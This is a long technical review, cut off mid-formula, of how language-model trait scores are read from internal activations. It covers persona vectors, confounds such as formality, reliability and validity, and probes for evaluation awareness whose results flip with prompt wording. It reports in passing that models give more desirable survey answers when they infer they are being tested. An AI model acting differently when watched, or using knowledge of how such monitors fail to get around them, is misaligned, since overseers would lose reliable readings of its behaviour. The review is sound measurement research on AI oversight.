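# How layer choice, topic and style affect the validity of trait readouts from language model activations

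## How a trait score is read from a model's activations

A trait readout is a score for how strongly a language model shows a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Analysts compute it from the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it processes text, rather than from the text itself. Chen and colleagues (2025) published an automated method for building such scores from little more than a short description of the trait, and most later work uses or adapts it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists uses including flagging an unwanted personality shift before the model starts to reply and finding training examples likely to cause one.

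Auditors want a score like this because the easy alternative, giving the model a personality questionnaire, yields poor evidence of its character. Lin (2025) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs* that models may agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research in which models gave more socially desirable answers to surveys of the Big Five, the standard five dimensions of human personality, once they could infer that they were being evaluated. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models endorsed thinking before acting but then often recommended impulsive actions.

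A trait score taken from activations does not depend on how the model describes itself, but it may still have little to do with how the model behaves. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions from descriptions of risk-taking people, one of them with a version of the Chen recipe, and added them to the activations of four models, a method called steering. Steering shifted questionnaire answers beyond the range produced by random directions in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire. On two tasks that trade reward against the risk of loss, it shifted the models' choices in none of 40 combinations.

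### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers typically a few thousand long, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in much of this research, has 28 layers, and Llama 3 70B has 80. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains this process for non-specialists.

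Each layer adds to the vector it receives, which is why researchers call the running vector the residual stream (*The Transformer Cookbook*, 2025). The vector that leaves layer 20 is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the first 20 layers added. An activation here is the residual stream vector for one token at one layer. A 200-token reply from a 28-layer model yields 5,600 activations, each thousands of numbers long, and a trait readout has to reduce them all to a single number.

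A trait score measures how far a model's activation lies along a direction that corresponds to the trait. Researchers have found such directions for many properties of a text, and the more strongly a property is present, the further the activation lies along its direction. The idea predates today's chatbots. Lambert recounts that in Word2vec, an early system that assigned vectors to words, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector near "queen".

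Projection measures how far an activation lies along a chosen direction, which is the point where a perpendicular from the activation meets a line in that direction. On a map, for example, a town's east and north coordinates can be combined into one number for how far north-east it lies. Two towns on the same line from north-west to south-east get the same number, however far apart they are. Differences at right angles to the chosen direction therefore don't affect the score, but any other difference does, whether or not it reflects the trait.

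### From contrasting prompts to a score

The analyst still needs the direction that belongs to the trait. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) demonstrate the whole procedure for altruism. They start with a one-sentence description of altruistic replies and have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas, on matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. They then give each dilemma to Qwen2.5-7B in ten different wrappers, for 500 combinations. A wrapper is the wording around a task, and here five wrappers push the model toward altruism and five push it away.

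In the original, larger recipe, as Kocielnik and colleagues restate it, a strong language model writes five pairs of contrasting system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message), 40 questions and a scoring guide. Half of the questions are for building the direction and half are for evaluating it. The model under study replies ten times to each combination of prompt and question.

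A model told to be altruistic may not reply altruistically, so a second language model, called the judge model, rates how strongly each reply shows the trait. Sun and Zhang have GPT-4.1-mini rate each reply from 0 to 100 and keep a pair only if the altruistic reply scores at least 50 and its counterpart scores below 50. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, require scores of at least 50 for both the intended trait and coherence. Kocielnik and colleagues did not filter replies, so their averages include some that a filter is meant to remove. For example, when asked about a free afternoon, OLMo-3-7B began its reply in both conditions by explaining that it was an AI without personal experiences.

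For each remaining reply, the analyst records the activations at every token and averages them separately at each layer. *SYNC* (2026) explains that the activations are averaged because a persona is carried by the whole response rather than by any single token. The average excludes the tokens of the wrapper and the question. If those tokens precede the reply during this step, they still affect the average, because attention carries information from them into the reply's tokens.

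What comes next is a subtraction. The trait direction, or persona vector, at layer ℓ is the average activation over the trait-showing replies minus the average over the trait-free ones, the so-called difference of means:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} \;-\; \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

Here S⁺ is the set of trait-showing replies that passed the filter, S⁻ is the set of trait-free ones, and aᵢ is the averaged activation of reply i at that layer. The formula gives a separate direction for each layer, so the analyst must choose one. According to Lambert, the usual choice is the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Sun and Zhang use layer 20 of 28 because it gave stable and interpretable results, while Wu and Henriksson use a layer near the middle of each model.

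With direction and layer fixed, any new text x receives a score. The analyst runs it through the model, averages its activations at the chosen layer in the same way, and takes the inner product with the direction, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

$$s(x) = \langle a_\ell(x),\, v_\ell \rangle$$

If the analyst first divides the direction by its own length, the result is the distance along the line to the point where the perpendicular lands. Sun and Zhang skip this step. Skipping it doesn't change how texts rank on a trait, but it makes the size of the scores depend on how far apart the two original averages were, so a score of 5 for altruism can't be compared with a score of 5 for forgiveness.

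A score of zero has no fixed meaning either. A constant shift in all activations would raise or lower every score together, so only comparisons between scores are safe. Even comparisons can be hard to interpret. When Sun and Zhang scored replies without any wrapper, the results looked much like those for the selfish wrappers. They could not tell whether the model is self-interested by default or whether selfishness lies along another direction that the altruism score does not measure.

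### The choices on the way

At nearly every step above, the analyst makes a choice that can change a text's score.

1. What to set against the trait. Wu and Henriksson contrast sycophantic replies with candid ones. Contrasting them with rude replies, or with the model's ordinary ones, would give another direction under the same name.
2. Which model writes the prompts. *PERSONA* (2026) compared several and found small gains from larger ones, though the test was how well the finished directions steered a model, not how well they read it.
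3. How to word the wrappers. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, worked with models that had no training in following instructions. They replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do.
4. Which questions to ask.
5. How many replies to collect, at what length and with how much randomness. Where the original recipe samples ten replies, Kocielnik and colleagues take the single most predictable one and stop it at 160 tokens.
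6. Whether to use the model's own replies at all. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) works from 200 ready-made pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure.
7. Which judge to use, where to put the threshold, and whether a failed reply takes its partner out with it.
8. Which tokens to read. Wu and Henriksson compute one version from the reply, one from the prompt and one from the last token of the prompt alone, and use the first. *Persona Non Grata* takes the last token of each sentence. Lambert describes scoring new conversations at the last prompt token, before the model has written a word.
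9. Which layer to read.
10. How to get from activations to a direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also tries the direction along which a whole collection of personas varies most, after subtracting their common average. *SYNC* includes a method that does not subtract averages at all and instead trains the vector on the preference between the two replies, judged by the probabilities that the model itself assigns to them.
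11. Whether to rescale the direction to length one.

Item 4 can cause problems that are easy to miss. Kocielnik and colleagues wanted a direction for risk-taking but reused twelve questions written for the Big Five, three of them about planning, deadlines and keeping track of tasks. Asked about deadlines, a bold character talks about spontaneity and a cautious one talks about being organised, so the replies differed in conscientiousness as well as risk-taking. Steering along the direction raised the models' self-reported conscientiousness, along with every other Big Five trait, although the replies suggested it would lower conscientiousness. Reading the replies is worthwhile, but it does not show what the direction contains. The original recipe calls for new questions for each trait, which would have avoided this mix-up.

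The question of partners in item 7 matters because two replies to the same dilemma share a topic, and subtracting one from the other cancels it. If the filter removes replies individually, as Wu and Henriksson's formula allows, one side may keep more replies about money and the other more about coworkers. Some of that difference in topic then ends up in the direction. Sun and Zhang avoid this problem by discarding whole pairs.

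### An example with formality

Pairing removes only what the two replies have in common. Suppose an activation had just two numbers, the first for the amount of the trait and the second for how formal the text is. If the wrapper that elicits the trait also makes the model write less formally, the trait-showing replies might average (2, −1) and the trait-free ones (0, 1). The difference of means is then (2, −2), and dividing it by its length, about 2.83, gives the unit direction (0.71, −0.71).

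If a reply gains 2 units of the trait and its formality stays the same, its score rises by 2 × 0.71, or about 1.41. If it instead becomes 2 units less formal and the trait stays the same, its score rises by (−2) × (−0.71), which is also about 1.41. A reader who sees only the score can't tell these two changes apart. The four combinations give the following scores:

| Reply | Trait | Formality | Score |
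|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, shows the trait | 2 | −1 | 2.12 |
| Formal, shows the trait | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Casual, does not show the trait | 0 | −1 | 0.71 |
| Formal, does not show the trait | 0 | 1 | −0.71 |

A formal reply that strongly expresses the trait and a casual reply that doesn't express it at all receive the same score, even though the arithmetic is correct. This happens because the contrast included differences in both the trait and formality, and subtraction can't separate the two.

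When asked about deadlines, the risk-seeking version of Qwen2.5-7B in Kocielnik and colleagues' examples begins "Ah, a looming deadline? Bring it on!" The cautious version writes that it "would approach it in a methodical and structured way". The replies differ about as plainly in register, the kind of language used, as they do in attitude to risk. *SYNC* presents two responses to one prompt as differing only in how they express the persona, which is true only if the persona includes everything the wrapper changes.

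If both sets of replies had been equally formal, with averages of (2, 0) and (0, 0), the direction would have been (1, 0) and formality would not have affected the score. *Persona Non Grata* tries to match length, topic and sentence structure for this reason. However, analysts can only match the properties they think of. The example is also simpler than a real model, where trait and formality may not occupy separate coordinates.

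### The vocabulary of measurement

Psychologists have dealt with this sort of problem for decades, and its terms come from them. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Lin's example of an unreliable instrument is a thermometer that gives one healthy person three readings in a row of about 99, 103 and 95 degrees Fahrenheit. Reliability has several forms. Test-retest reliability means that the same test gives similar results on another occasion. Parallel-forms reliability means that differently worded versions of the test agree, and internal consistency means that its separate items agree with each other. A readout easily achieves test-retest reliability, since the same text in the same model produces almost the same activations each time. Parallel-forms reliability is harder to achieve, because a second analyst who writes new wrappers for the same trait should get a direction that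 ranks texts in roughly the same order.

Poor reliability limits how strongly a measure can correlate with anything else. The maximum correlation is the square root of the measure's reliability, so a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can reach at most about 0.63, even against a measure with no error.

A measurement has construct validity if it accurately reflects the construct it is intended to measure, and a construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a personality trait or mathematical ability (Kearns, 2026, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*). Lin adds that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores, not to the instrument. For example, a clinical thermometer in boiling water steadily shows its own maximum, which reveals almost nothing about the water. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example that a test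 for sycophancy should not merely measure politeness. It also calls for invariance, meaning that a test should work the same way across models and settings. A prompt that measures uncertainty in one model may measure the policy on refusals in another.

Convergent evidence of construct validity is agreement between a score and other measures of the same trait. Sun and Zhang's games provide some, since wrappers that encouraged altruism raised both the projections and the judge's ratings, and the games with higher ratings also had higher projections. Discriminant evidence is evidence that a score stays the same when a different attribute changes and the target trait does not. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) calls an attribute that is distinct from the target but possibly correlated with it a nuisance attribute. Formality was the nuisance attribute in the example above. Convergent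 evidence would not have exposed it, because the replies with more of the trait did score higher.

Nor would the most common measure of success. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Klein shows with a few lines of algebra how little a perfect value can mean. Let T be 1 if a text has the target property and 0 if not, and let N be the same for a nuisance attribute. Compare two scores:

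$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With α at 0.5, positive cases score 1 or 1.5 on the second measure and negative cases score 0 or 0.5. Every positive case still scores higher than every negative case, so both measures have an AUROC of 1, but the second shifts by half the distance between the classes whenever the nuisance variable changes. Klein's experiments concern sentiment and occupation, not character traits, but the algebra holds for any score.

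The direction in the formality example can do worse than that. If every reply had activations exactly equal to its group's average, the direction would separate the replies it was computed from with an AUROC of 1. On a set containing only formal replies that show the trait and casual replies that do not, it would give every reply the same score, 0.71, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

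## The view that trait readouts are stable enough to use

The formality example shows how a trait readout can go wrong, but its numbers are invented, so we can't use it to estimate how often real readouts fail. People who rely on readouts have evidence from real models that the scores stay similar when the wording changes, and that the directions used to compute them affect what a model writes.

Trait readouts also meet a practical need. Someone who designs a companion chatbot usually learns what character the system prompt produces only by talking to the chatbot. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes an interface that reads eight traits from the activations at the last token of the prompt and displays them before the first conversation.

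More reliable questionnaires would not meet that need. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes scales with an internal consistency between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect, and still reports a gap between models' self-reports and their behavior. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, researchers derived test scenarios directly from the questionnaire statements, yet a model's self-report often failed to predict its rank among 25 models on the same trait.

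### Steadier scores than questionnaires

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, wanted to measure how much of a trait a model shows when nobody asks for it. Their method, Persona-Vector Neutrality Interpolation (PVNI), uses a prompt that promotes the trait, one that suppresses it and a neutral one. A judge model rates the replies at the two poles from 0 to 100, and the averages serve as anchors, s₊ and s₋. The judge never rates the neutral replies. Their activations determine where the model falls between the anchors:

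$$c = \frac{\langle \bar h_0 - \bar h_-,\; \bar h_+ - \bar h_- \rangle}{\lVert \bar h_+ - \bar h_- \rVert^2}, \qquad \hat s = s_- + c\,(s_+ - s_-)$$

Here h̄₊, h̄₋ and h̄₀ are the average activations under the three prompts. The weight c is 0 if the neutral replies project to the same point as the negative pole, and 1 if they project to the same point as the positive pole. With anchors of 10 and 90 and a weight of 0.4, the model's score is 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42. Unlike a raw score, this score does not depend on constant shifts in the activations or on the length of the direction.

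Ma and colleagues scored three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the Big Five, using ten sets of prompts for each of two kinds of rewording. They compared PVNI with two questionnaires and a judge's ratings of open-ended replies. PVNI had the smallest standard deviation in all 30 combinations of model, trait and kind of rewording. For neuroticism in Qwen2.5-7B, changing the questions gave standard deviations of 18.1 and 9.0 points on the questionnaires, 2.9 for the judge's ratings and 0.8 for PVNI.

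This is good evidence of parallel-forms reliability. The test was probably harder for PVNI than for the questionnaires, because PVNI was given entirely new questions or new instructions for the poles, while the questionnaire items were only paraphrased. The judge's ratings are a closer comparison because they used the same kinds of variants as PVNI, and there the margin was sometimes tiny (0.68 against 0.69 for agreeableness in Qwen2.5-7B).

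Some of the steadiness may come from how Ma and colleagues calculate the score. They clip the weight to between 0 and 1, so the score can never fall outside the anchors. If the neutral replies project beyond the positive pole, the weight stays at 1 however far beyond it they are, and the score is the judge's average rating of replies that the model wrote under instructions to show the trait.

A more demanding check is whether PVNI agrees with the other methods about which model has more of a trait. These are the scores for openness, with standard deviations, when the questions changed:

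| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 5.8 | 97.5 ± 6.1 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 86.0 ± 3.4 | 80.2 ± 2.8 |
| Judge's ratings of replies | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 96.2 ± 1.9 | 75.2 ± 3.6 |
| PVNI | 83.6 ± 0.8 | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 90.3 ± 0.7 |

Each of the four methods ranks the three models in a different order. Some of the gaps are too small to matter, but PVNI places Mistral 15 points above the judge's ratings of its replies. Ma and colleagues claim that their method reduces variance across prompts, and their results support this. They don't claim that its absolute levels are right.

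### Building the same direction twice

In that study, one model, GPT-5.2, generated the contrasting prompts. *PERSONA* compared prompts written by four language models, building Big Five directions from each set and using them to steer Llama 3 8B on PersonalityBench, a test of personality control. Prompts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a mean score of 9.60, almost the same as the 9.61 from fine-tuning. Prompts from three Qwen2.5 models, in descending order of size, gave 9.28, 9.05 and 8.93. All four sets beat prompting Llama to adopt the personality, which scored 8.39.

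An analyst therefore doesn't need a frontier model to write prompts that produce a working steering direction. But the four versions may still give different readouts, because quite different directions can steer toward the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues built three directions for evil in OLMo-3-7B, from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three made the model's text more evil, yet the cosine between any two was below 0.5. Cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Replacing the judge that filtered the replies changed the directions much less. The cosine between the old and new directions was at least 0.93 for each trait.

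How much a low cosine matters for readouts depends on how activations vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations across a set of texts, the scores from directions u and v correlate at

$$\operatorname{corr} = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two readouts would equal the cosine between their directions, and a cosine of 0.5 would mean that one readout explained only a quarter of the variance in the other. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the correlation could be higher or lower than the cosine. Scoring the same texts with both directions would show the actual correlation.

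The most encouraging evidence on rebuilding directions comes from Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*. For each of 388 traits in Qwen2.5-7B, they built up to five separate directions, each from a different pair of fictional characters at opposite ends of the trait. Directions for the same trait had a median correlation of 0.595, against 0.003 for directions from different traits. Averaging should improve on this. By the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts reliability after averaging, two independent averages of five such directions would correlate at about

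$$\frac{5 \times 0.595}{1 + 4 \times 0.595} \approx 0.88$$

The different character pairs shared the same scenarios and the same judge, however, so whatever those contributed to the directions counts as agreement too.

### Directions that form early and last

The main experiment by Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggests that trait directions begin to form early in pretraining. If they came only from the final stages of training, or from the instructions in a system prompt, they might be too superficial to use in an audit. The researchers tried to build directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 checkpoints, which are copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its pretraining. The earliest copies could not write coherently enough for this to work. Usable directions first appeared within 0.22% of pretraining, after roughly 13 billion tokens, though not for every trait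 at once. The evil direction already had nearly its full steering effect by then, while humour was barely steerable even at the end.

The early directions also steered the finished model, after instruction tuning and two further rounds of training. Directions from later checkpoints had stronger effects. Training on preferences between pairs of replies weakened steering toward evil and sycophancy but did not eliminate it. Results were broadly similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that directions for evil taken from most of its pretraining checkpoints had almost no effect on the finished version.

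The researchers tested random directions and content-free ones, made by scrambling the labels on the same replies, to see whether any push of the same size would have the same effect. Both had effects close to zero, while the real directions had effects three to ten times as large. This is strong evidence that the labelled contrast contains something with a causal effect on the model's output.

A lasting effect on output does not mean that the readout measures the same thing throughout training. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so scores from the two could differ a lot even though both steer the model. It is also unclear how much of the trait the early directions captured. In one example from a copy of the model trained on 21 billion tokens, the prompt has a manager ask Alex whether a bad new process is an improvement. Under steering toward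 sycophancy, the model wrote that Alex's clients were all happy and that "They loved him." The judge gave this 79 out of 100 for sycophancy, but the passage is more cheerful than flattering, and steering toward cheerfulness might have produced a similar score.

### A match with human impressions

Geng and colleagues took their standard from outside the model, using an online quiz in which 3.4 million anonymous raters gave 77 million ratings of fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. For every pair of scales, they calculated how strongly the ratings correlated across 2,000 characters. They then built a direction for each scale in Qwen2.5-7B from replies in which the model played characters at either end of the scale, and calculated how similar each pair of directions was.

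The 385 traits gave 73,920 pairs, each with one value from people and one from the model. The two sets of values correlated at 0.765. Near-synonyms could inflate this figure, since any system that represents "kind" and "caring" as similar will match people on that pair. Removing such pairs lowered the correlation only to 0.708.

The choice of characters is a more serious concern, because the researchers picked them using the same human ratings. If people rate one character as both kind and warm, the model may play that character in the prompts used to build both directions, and the two will be similar for that reason alone. Geng and colleagues tested this with prompts that named only the trait. For the 220 traits where every version of the prompt worked, the correlation was 0.635 without characters and 0.775 with them, so the characters strengthened the match but were not its only source.

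A match between the relationships among trait directions and those in human judgments is still weak evidence that any single readout is valid. Two broad dimensions, roughly intellectual competence and social warmth, accounted for 59% of the variance among the model's 385 directions. People judge personality on similar dimensions. Readouts that measured only different mixtures of competence and warmth could therefore match human judgments fairly well without separating related traits.

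Geng and colleagues also tested the readouts directly on 256 characters they had not used to build the directions. They ran quotations from these characters through the model and compared each character's trait scores with the human ratings. The median correlation was 0.328 across all 385 traits, and 0.403 across the 195 whose relationships had best matched the human ones. About 95% of characters had a positive correlation on the full set.

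The positive correlation is impressive for directions built from a different kind of text, but it could arise even if the readout didn't distinguish one character from another. If nearly all dialogue scored as fairly articulate and people rated most characters as fairly articulate, the correlation would still be positive. The baseline doesn't rule this out, because shuffling the trait labels also destroys any profile that most characters share. Comparing each character's dialogue with another character's ratings would show how much of the correlation comes from that shared profile.

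The readout's failures count against another possible explanation, that the model recognises famous lines and recalls what people say about the character. Little John's blunt lines made him score as cold and self-interested, although people rate him as a warm companion. Denny Crane, a declining, absent-minded lawyer, seemed focused because he speaks confidently. Geng and colleagues conclude that the readout picks up a "speech persona", the character conveyed by someone's words. This significantly limits its use to auditors, because a model can sound considerate while doing something inconsiderate.

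### What two models do by default

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used trait directions to map 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits cover clinical conversation, general personality and style, primary school teaching, and work as an AI agent. For each trait, the researchers had a judge model rate ordinary replies from 0 to 100, then steered toward the trait and recorded the average gain at the highest steering strength.

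They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points. Steerable traits started below 70 and gained at least 10. Intractable traits started below 70 and gained less, or gave the researchers no usable direction to begin with. The table gives the number of natural, steerable and intractable traits, in that order:

| Domain | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
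|---|---|---|
| Clinical (17 traits) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General (19 traits) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching (8 traits) | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agent work (9 traits) | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the model refused to produce the examples needed for evil.

A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinical traits desirable and ten undesirable. Both models had the same six natural traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, and all six were on the desirable list. The only mismatch was the seventh desirable trait, an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable in moderation but the models did not show strongly by default.

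This agreement has limited relevance to readouts, because whether a trait counts as natural depends mostly on the judge's rating of ordinary replies, which requires no activations. Zeng and colleagues found that a quick screen based on unsteered replies gave the same label as the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The single psychologist's verdict therefore mainly supports the judge's picture of how the models behave. Neither the labels nor the comparison with the psychologist uses a score from projecting activations onto a trait direction.

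The directions add evidence of causal effect, although gains are hard to interpret near the top of the scale. A trait that starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points, so it counts as natural however well its direction works. In *PERSONA*, for example, steering toward dependability barely changed the score, from 93.5 to 92.7, but steering away from it lowered the score to 68.9. The direction worked, but the model had little room to become more dependable.

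Zeng and colleagues did not compare their directions with random or content-free ones. This matters most for traits such as exaggeration and hallucination, which were among the most steerable in Qwen3-8B, because a strong enough disturbance might produce either trait even if the direction isn't specific to it. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so one of the two models rated its own replies. The labels are fairly robust to the cut-offs. Moving the 70-point threshold by 5 points either way changed none of them, and moving the 10-point threshold by the same amount changed at most 10 per model.

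### Predicting what a model will do

Auditors would most like a readout to warn them before a model misbehaves. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested whether one could, using a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters. Models assigned 275 different roles first answered harmless questions, and each reply was scored by projecting it onto the direction. The models then received a harmful request. The first score correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second turn at between 0.39 and 0.52, so it explained about 15% to 27% of the variance. Models that still scored close to the usual assistant very rarely gave harmful answers.

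The score could be useful as a warning, but it does not measure harmfulness. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. The role prompt also influenced both turns, so the word "demon" in the prompt would have been a better warning than the score.

Karny and colleagues report closer relationships, but with an easier target. For each trait, they had Claude Haiku write 25 system prompts that asked for the trait at levels from 1 to 5, and checked whether the readout from Llama 3.2 3B rose with the level. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in scores for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination. The researchers chose the layer with the best average result on these same prompts, so the figures are probably somewhat inflated. More importantly,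 the levels describe what each prompt asked for, and a chatbot may not behave as its prompt asks.

In the user study that followed, 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support and guessed which traits it would have. Karny and colleagues concluded that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 analysable traits. The study measured accuracy by agreement with the readout, so any disagreement counted as the person's error. People who saw the readout trusted their chatbots more than people who did not.

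## The view that a readout reflects its prompt and pipeline more than the model

Every direction described so far depends on the prompts used to build it, and different prompts for the same trait would have produced a different direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) presents the strongest evidence that changing the prompts can move scores far enough to reverse a study's conclusion. The study concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that someone is testing it, and includes no character traits. It is relevant to trait readouts because it builds directions with the same difference-of-means method, here comparing prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that read like ordinary use.

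*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers took questions such as whether the model knew it was being evaluated, and subtracted the activations for one answer from those for the other. The resulting direction separated test questions from real user requests with an AUROC of 0.816. Two later studies used the method to compare models of different sizes, and their results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose with size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found that AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as Gemma 2 models got larger, and followed no steady trend in Qwen2.5.

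### Thirty-six pairs of framings

Noël wrote six framings that announce an evaluation, such as a benchmark or a certification, and six that describe ordinary deployment, such as a private chat or an agent's job. Matching each evaluation framing with each deployment framing gave 36 pairs, which Noël calls wrappers, a term also used below. Every framing surrounded the same task text, so two directions from one model could differ only because of the framings.

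Every direction then had to separate 400 prompts that had played no part in building it, half of them test questions and half real user requests. The model's score is the largest distance from guessing at any layer:

$$S = \max_\ell \left| \text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5 \right|$$

A score of 0 means chance-level separation at every layer, and 0.5 means perfect separation at one or more layers. Because the score uses an absolute value, a direction scores the same whether it ranks the prompts in the right order or the reverse.

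The main analysis covers Qwen2.5 in four sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In the following examples, the evaluation framing is a trial that an oversight team is watching, and only the deployment framing changes. The last column shows the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
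| Service behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to describe deployment as an agent's job would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, but describing it as a private chat would lead to the opposite conclusion. Across all 36 wrappers, the correlation between model size and measured test awareness ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative values.

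However, extreme correlations are easy to get with only four models. If size and score were unrelated and the scores normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be equally likely, and 36 wrappers should produce some near both ends. The range alone therefore suggests that size has no consistent effect, but not that the wording is responsible. Repeating the analysis on separate halves of the 400 prompts gives better evidence. The slopes for the 36 wrappers correlated at 0.776 between halves, or 0.874 after the Spearman-Brown correction for halving the set. Each wrapper's trend is therefore reproducible on new prompts, at least for the same four models.

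Noël also repeated the design on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. The correlations ran from −0.622 to +0.999 in Qwen3 and from −0.843 to +0.995 in OLMo-2. In OLMo-2, 83% of the correlations were positive, so most wordings would have led to the same conclusion.

### More items do not fix the direction

Directions from two halves of one item set, with the same wrapper, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wrappers had a cosine of 0.37, or about 68 degrees. This comparison covers ten models from four families, a broader sample than the one used for the correlations with size.

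The near-perfect agreement between halves follows from the design. When the same task text appears on both sides, subtraction removes most of what is specific to the task and leaves the difference between the framings. The direction from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. Adding tasks makes the estimate more precise, but it is still an estimate of the direction for that wrapper. Only 27.3% of the variance among directions was common to all wrappers, while 39.9% was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5% to the deployment framing.

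Comparing split halves is a common way to check a direction, but it can miss this problem. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes directions for 1,036 concepts, each checked by splitting its stories into two sets of 500 per pole. For every concept, the distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. This is good evidence that the sample of stories was large enough. However, a feature shared by all the stories for one pole, such as a habit of their writer, would appear in both halves and make them agree.

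Noël averaged activations over all the prompt's tokens, including the words of the framing. Reading only the last token gave almost the same result, with cosines of 0.35 between wrappers and 0.98 within them, so including those words in the average doesn't seem to explain the framing's influence. But the last token still receives information about the framing through attention, so this result doesn't show what would happen with activations from a model's replies.

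### How generalizability theory divides a score

Suppose several teachers grade essays by the same pupils on several topics. The grades vary because some pupils write better, some teachers are stricter, some topics are harder, and a particular teacher may like a particular pupil's style. An ordinary reliability coefficient treats all variation except differences in the pupils' ability as error. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates each source of variation separately, so a researcher can see whether more teachers or more topics would make the grades more reliable.

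The pupil is the object of measurement, and the teachers and topics are facets, meaning conditions that could have been different. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, explains that any single measurement is a sample from all the measurements that someone could have taken. In Noël's study the object is the model, and the facets are wrappers and items. The score of model m with wrapper w on items i is a sum of effects:

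$$X_{mwi} = \mu + m + w + i + (mw) + (mi) + (wi) + e$$

μ is the overall average, and each letter is the effect of the corresponding model, wrapper or item sample. The bracketed terms are interactions, and e is the residual. The variance of each term across the design is its variance component.

A wrapper that raises every model's score by 0.05 has an effect w but does not change the models' order. An interaction changes the order, as in the table above, where the 7B model scores highest when deployment is an agent's job and the 0.5B model does when deployment is a private chat.

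For ranking models, the error therefore consists of the interactions that involve the model. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to divide each such interaction by the number of conditions averaged over. With k wrappers and n blocks of items, the reliability of the ranking is:

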